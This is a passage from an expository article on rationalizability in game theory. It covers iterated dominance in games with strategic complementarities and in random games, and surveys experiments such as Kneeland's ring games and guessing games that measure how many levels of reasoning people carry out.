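They prove that in such games each player has a largest and a smallest strategy that survive iterated strict dominance, even if only dominance by pure strategies counts. The profile of largest strategies and the profile of smallest strategies are both Nash equilibria, so they are also the largest and smallest profiles in R.

Suppose two colleagues each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. If one chooses s and the other chooses t, the first gets 2s·b(t) - s², where this table gives b(t).

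| Colleague's effort t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b(t)** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The best reply to a colleague's effort t is b(t), which never falls as t rises. The highest effort is 5, and the best reply to it is 4, which gives a payoff of 16, while 5 gives 15. The advantage of 4 over 5 is at least as large against any lower effort, so 4 strictly dominates 5. Once 5 is eliminated, a colleague can choose at most 4. The best reply to 4 is 3, and by the same reasoning 3 strictly dominates 4. The best reply to 3 is 3, so elimination from the top stops there.

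Starting from the lowest effort, the best reply to 0 is 1. Effort 1 is better than 0 against an idle colleague, and its advantage is at least as large against a busier one, so it strictly dominates 0. The best reply to 1 is 1, so the process stops there. Efforts 1, 2 and 3 remain, and both (1, 1) and (3, 3) are equilibria. No pure equilibrium uses 2, but it is rationalizable because it is the best reply for a player who thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely.

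The general proof also starts once from the top and once from the bottom. From the top, the profile moves down until it settles, perhaps only in the limit. Because payoffs are continuous, each strategy in the limit is a best reply to the others. The argument from the bottom is the same. If each player's payoff also rises with the others' strategies, as it does in this example, everyone prefers the highest equilibrium. Each colleague gets 9 at (3, 3) and 1 at (1, 1).

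If the game has only one pure Nash equilibrium, the two paths must meet there, so R contains a single profile, however many players there are. For example, suppose two firms without costs set prices p and r for different products, and the first sells 1 - 2p + r units. Its best reply is (1 + r)/4, and by symmetry the other firm's is (1 + p)/4. Starting from prices between 0 and 1, successive rounds leave the intervals [1/4, 1/2], [5/16, 3/8], [21/64, 11/32], and so on, which shrink to 1/3. Milgrom and Roberts show that price competition with several standard demand functions, including linear ones, has a unique pure equilibrium, so each firm has only one rationalizable price.

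In Cournot competition, when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less, which is the opposite of complementarity. Xavier Vives brought the two-firm game within the theory by reversing the order of one firm's strategies, so that a "higher" strategy for that firm means a lower output. A higher strategy by either firm then makes the other want a higher one too. This doesn't work with three firms, because at least two must have their strategies ordered the same way, and a higher strategy by one of those two still makes the other want a lower one.

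The theorem is less informative when the bounds are wide. Milgrom and Roberts note that the highest and lowest strategy profiles in the game may be equilibria, in which case the bounds exclude nothing.

### Games with random payoffs

Economic models have structure that may make them unusually easy or hard to solve. To study games without that structure, theorists draw every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution and ask how often iterated strict dominance leaves a single profile.

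*Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) calculates this chance for dominance by pure strategies. If one player has two strategies and the other has m, the chance is

2 × (2m)! / (m! × m! × 4^m).

Suppose one player has two strategies, the other has m, and payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The chance that iterated strict dominance leaves a single strategy for each player is 75% for m = 2, 35% for m = 10 and 11% for m = 100. If both players have m strategies, the chance is below 5% once m reaches 7. Among the games that dominance does solve, the number of rounds needed grows rapidly with the number of strategies.

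Elimination is more useful in lopsided games, even if it leaves more than one profile. When one player has two strategies and the other has 100, only about five of the 100 survive the first round on average.

Lotteries can dominate strategies that no pure strategy does, so R may be smaller than these calculations suggest. Pei and Takahashi (2019), in *Rationalizable strategies in random games*, study R directly, mainly in symmetric two-player games with m strategies each. They begin with players who are certain of the opponent's choice. Draw an arrow from each strategy to the best reply to it. The strategies that certain beliefs can justify at every level are those that lie on a cycle of arrows. Since each arrow is equally likely to point to any strategy, the chance that exactly k strategies lie on cycles is

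(k/m) × (1 - 1/m) × (1 - 2/m) × ... × (1 - (k - 1)/m).

The typical number of surviving strategies grows like the square root of m, and the average is about 12 when m = 100. The chance that only one strategy survives is 1/m. Allowing probabilistic beliefs can only add strategies, so R contains a single profile at most 1% of the time when m = 100.

The number of rationalizable strategies is at least the number of point-rationalizable strategies and at most the number of strategies that no pure strategy strictly dominates. Pei and Takahashi show that it can come close to either bound, depending on the distribution of payoffs. But if the distribution has a finite third moment, which limits how often extreme payoffs occur, the probability that every strategy is rationalizable approaches one as the number of strategies m grows.

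A rough calculation shows why. When payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and m = 100, any given strategy has an expected payoff of about 0.75 against the belief that puts equal probability on the 50 opposing strategies against which it does best. Every other strategy has an expected payoff of about 0.5 against that belief, with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so it is very unlikely that any of them does better. Almost every strategy is therefore a best reply to some belief, and if the first round removes nothing, neither do later ones.

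Pei and Takahashi's results extend to asymmetric two-player games but not to games with more players. With three players and ten strategies each, a player faces 100 joint strategies, and the chance that a given strategy is a best reply to none of them is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Nearly every strategy is therefore a best reply to some belief held with certainty, so allowing probabilistic beliefs justifies few additional strategies.

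Pure Nash equilibria remain scarce in the same games. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites Rinott and Scarsini's result that the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or strategies grows. A large random game therefore has no pure equilibrium about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and more than one about 26% of the time.

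## How many rounds of this reasoning do people carry out?

Experiments can test how many applications of ρ people's choices survive. Each application after the first adds a level of belief in rationality. If the experimenter has the payoffs right, a player whose choice fails a round either was not rational or doubted the others' reasoning. Surviving a round does not prove that the player reasoned that far.

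Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, describe a game in which two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and earn more the closer their number is to half of the other's. Only 1 survives every round, but a player who happens to expect 2 also names 1, after a single step of reasoning. The number of rounds that someone's choices survive is therefore an upper bound on their level of reasoning about rationality.

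### Kneeland's ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games in which each round of elimination affects a different player. Four players each choose a, b or c, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's. The table numbers the players as in *Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016). Each cell lists the player's payoffs when the neighbour plays a, b and c, in that order.

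| Player | Neighbour | Playing a | Playing b | Playing c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first game | 4 | 12, 16, 14 | 8, 12, 10 | 6, 10, 8 |
| 1, second game | 4 | 8, 12, 10 | 6, 10, 8 | 12, 16, 14 |
| 2, both games | 1 | 20, 14, 8 | 16, 2, 18 | 0, 16, 16 |
| 3, both games | 2 | 14, 18, 4 | 20, 8, 14 | 0, 16, 18 |
| 4, both games | 3 | 8, 20, 12 | 0, 8, 16 | 18, 12, 6 |

Player 1's strictly dominant action is a in the first game and c in the second. No other player has a dominated action, so the first application of ρ affects only player 1. The second leaves player 2 with only the best reply to player 1's action, which is a in the first game and b in the second. The third leaves player 3 with b in the first game and a in the second, and the fourth leaves player 4 with a and c, respectively. Every step uses strict dominance, so the games test rationalizability. Correlated and independent beliefs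 give the same result because each player's payoff depends on the action of only one opponent.

Each subject played all four positions in both games, with new anonymous opponents each time and no feedback until the end. Players 2, 3 and 4 have the same payoffs in both games, so they have a reason to change their action only if they consider player 1's payoffs. Kneeland assumed that a person who reasons k levels deep ignores the payoffs of anyone k or more steps along the chain, and so plays the same action in both games when k or more steps from player 1. She assigned each subject to the closest predicted pattern, allowing one deviation in the eight choices.

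On this measure, 93% of subjects are rational and 71% also believe that others are rational. A third level of reasoning fits 44% of subjects, and a fourth fits 22%. Kneeland published the choices of all 116 subjects, so surviving choices can also be counted directly, without her assumption and without allowing any deviations. The choices of 110 subjects survive one application of ρ, those of 79 survive two, those of 46 survive three and those of 21 survive all four.

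### Replications

Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, suspected that Kneeland's payoffs made some of the right answers too easy to find. In the first game, the surviving action for players 2, 3 and 4 is also the row with the largest total payoff, so a subject who just adds up each row will choose it. In Kneeland's main sessions, 82.5% of subjects chose player 4's surviving action in the first game, but only 41.3% in the second.

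Jin ran new versions with 192 students. When the surviving actions no longer had the largest totals, over 40% of subjects still reached the third level, as in Kneeland's data. In another version, the surviving actions of three players in one of the two games had the smallest totals and included a payoff of zero, and only about 10% of subjects reached the third level. There, 17 subjects tended to choose the surviving action unless its row contained a zero. A possible zero matters only to someone who is unsure what the neighbour will do, so these subjects probably understood the game but doubted that the others did.

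Kneeland's assumption also held up less well in Jin's data. According to Chen and colleagues, Lim and Xiong found a more serious problem in 2016, when more than three quarters of their subjects changed their actions between two *identical* ring games. Later studies have therefore often counted surviving choices directly.

The table shows this count for Kneeland's data and two later experiments. Chen and colleagues had 293 students play ring games with nearly the same payoffs as Kneeland's, as well as two-person guessing games where the target was one third, one half or two thirds of the other player's number. Each student played once against choices that other students had made earlier and once against computer players described as fully rational. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) had 295 students play new ring games with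 four actions per player.

| Share whose choices survive at least | One round | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeland, ring games | 95% | 68% | 40% | 18% |
| Friedenberg and Kneeland, ring games | 91% | 46% | 17% | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues, ring games, earlier choices | 98% | 48% | 21% | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues, ring games, computers | 99% | 59% | 34% | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues, guessing games, earlier choices | 87% | 39% | 20% | 16% |
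| Chen and colleagues, guessing games, computers | 85% | 47% | 36% | 30% |

Almost everyone avoids strictly dominated strategies in the ring games, but in most of these experiments only about half of the subjects make choices that survive a second round of elimination. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the level an experiment assigns to a person can depend on the game it uses. Chen and colleagues report that the correlation in that study between people's levels in ring games and in a standard guessing game was only 0.10.

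### Which guessing games test rationalizability?

The two-person guessing game in which each player's target is half the other's number works like the halving game from earlier. Strict dominance removes every number above 50, then above 25, 13, 7 and so on until only 1 is left, so the game can be used to test rationalizability.

In the best-known guessing game, often called the beauty contest, many players each name a number up to 100, and a fixed prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. A player who is certain that everyone else will name 100 wins the whole prize with any number from 67 to 99, just as with 66, so all of these guesses are best replies. Lower numbers dominate them only weakly. An experimenter who counts a guess of 90 as irrational therefore applies a stricter standard than rationalizability.

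Another popular experiment, the 11–20 game, cannot test rationalizability. Two people each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, and the best reply to 11 is 20. Every amount is therefore rationalizable, so no choice can show that a player stopped reasoning.

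Researchers use this game to study the *level-k* model instead. The model assumes some simple behaviour for "level-0" players. Level-1 players choose a best reply to that behaviour, level-2 players to level 1, and so on. The model's results depend on what people think level-0 players do. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) repeated a version of the 11–20 game that rearranges the numbers so that 19 is the level-9 choice instead of the level-1 choice. Choices still concentrated on 19 and 20, and people who reasoned further were systematically wrong about what level-0 players did.

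### Limited ability or doubts about others?

Someone whose choices survive two rounds but not three may be unable to think any further, or may see the next step but doubt that the others have thought that far. Friedenberg and colleagues explain why the difference matters outside the laboratory. If ability is the limit, people may think harder when the stakes are high, and the limit may disappear. But doubts about others can persist however high the stakes are, for example between two executives who have seen each other make bad decisions.

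The simplest way to remove doubts about the other player is to have one person play both roles. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) did this with a two-person guessing game, in which each subject chose both numbers and was paid the sum of the two payoffs. Chen and colleagues report that 69% still missed the best answer, which was to choose 0 for both numbers. Since these subjects had no other player to doubt, their mistakes must come from limited understanding of the game.

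Chen and colleagues had subjects play against computers and tried to make them certain that the computers were rational. They told subjects that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, believed every participant did the same, and believed every participant believed this about the computers. The share of subjects whose choices survived four rounds rose from 15% to 25% in the ring games and from 16% to 30% in the guessing games. Doubts about other people had evidently held some subjects back. But the choices of 41% still failed to survive two rounds in the ring games, which suggests that many subjects had reached the limit of their ability. The instructions may also have taught some subjects to reason in steps, in which case the increase overstates the role of doubt.

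When subjects played against computers, 38% reached the same level in both kinds of game, compared with the 33% expected if the levels were unrelated. The difference is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. When they played against choices that other people had made earlier, subjects reached the same level in both kinds of game no more often than chance predicts. This is modest evidence that people have a stable reasoning ability that their beliefs about opponents partly hide.

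Jin separates limited reasoning ability from doubts about what others believe by changing the order of moves. In a three-player chain, player 1 has a dominant action, player 2 responds to player 1, and player 3 responds to player 2. If everyone moves at once, player 3 must believe that player 2 believes player 1 is rational. If player 2 sees player 1's action before moving, player 3 needs only to believe that both are rational, but still has to work through all three steps. Someone who can reason through three steps but doubts that player 2 believes player 1 is rational should therefore choose correctly only in the second version, while someone who can manage only two steps should fail in both.

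Using four-player versions of this design, Jin studied 50 people who had reached exactly two levels in the ordinary games. Of these, 21 appeared to be limited by ability, 21 by their beliefs about the other players, and eight fitted neither group. Of 39 people who had reached three levels, 15 appeared to be limited by ability and 20 by their beliefs. The two-level subjects classed as limited by ability also scored much lower on a short test of whether people check their intuitive answers, which supports the classification. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, likewise find that cognitive ability and experience predict higher levels of reasoning when people choose strategies for a whole repeated game.

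### Reasoning about opponents who may not be rational

Friedenberg and Kneeland look for people who reason carefully about an opponent without being certain that the opponent is rational. In Kneeland's games, the second game is the first with player 1's rows relabeled. If player 2 thinks player 1 has some method for choosing, even a silly one, player 2 should expect player 1's action to change with the labels.

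Suppose player 2 thinks that player 1 chooses the dominant action with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks the row that contains a lucky number, 6. In the first game, player 2's best reply is a, the surviving action. In the second game, b survives, but player 2 chooses c because its expected payoff is 16, compared with 14.8 for b. Given this kind of doubt, player 2 would choose b only if at least 87.5% sure that player 1 is rational. Player 2's choices fail the second round even though they respond to player 1's payoffs, so player 2 can think about player 1 and still fail it.

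Friedenberg and Kneeland could classify 267 of their 295 subjects. Of these, 60% showed a gap between how far they reasoned about others and how far they were certain of others' rationality. About half of the 267 made choices that survived only one round of elimination, yet about half also responded to payoffs all the way along the four-player chain.

Random mistakes could produce similar patterns, so Friedenberg and Kneeland gave some subjects a version with a different table for player 1. The change left every round of elimination the same, so mistakes by player 2 should have looked the same in both versions. Among subjects who reasoned at least as far as player 1's payoffs, 28% chose one particular pair of non-surviving actions as player 2 in the first version, compared with 1% in the other. For players 3 and 4, the differences were not statistically significant, so the case against random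 mistakes is strongest for the second step of reasoning.

The 60% figure is not directly comparable with Jin's finding that the two causes were roughly equal in strength. Jin's subjects had to find the right answer after one more step, whereas Friedenberg and Kneeland's only had to respond consistently to someone's payoffs, which is easier.

Subjects who doubted the others also had higher expected payoffs. Among subjects who responded to payoffs along the whole chain, those whose choices survived all four rounds had an average expected payoff of £13.31 against the other participants' actual choices, compared with £14.61 for those whose choices failed earlier.

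Much of the variation between experiments may arise because player 2 needs to be more confident in some games than in others that player 1 will play the dominant action. Among rational subjects, 76% chose player 2's surviving actions in Kneeland's games, 57% and 48% did in Friedenberg and Kneeland's two versions, and fewer than 18% did in a 2021 experiment by Sprenger and Zhao. All of these choices need only one level of belief in rationality. If player 2's doubts follow simple rules of thumb, such as expecting player 1 to favour rows with large totals, the surviving actions can be best in the version where 57% chose them when player 2 is about 58% sure of player 1's dominant action. In the other version, player 2 must be about 77% sure. Friedenberg and Kneeland calculate that the required confidence is lowest in Kneeland's games and highest in Sprenger and Zhao's, so subjects chose the surviving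 actions less often in games that required more confidence.
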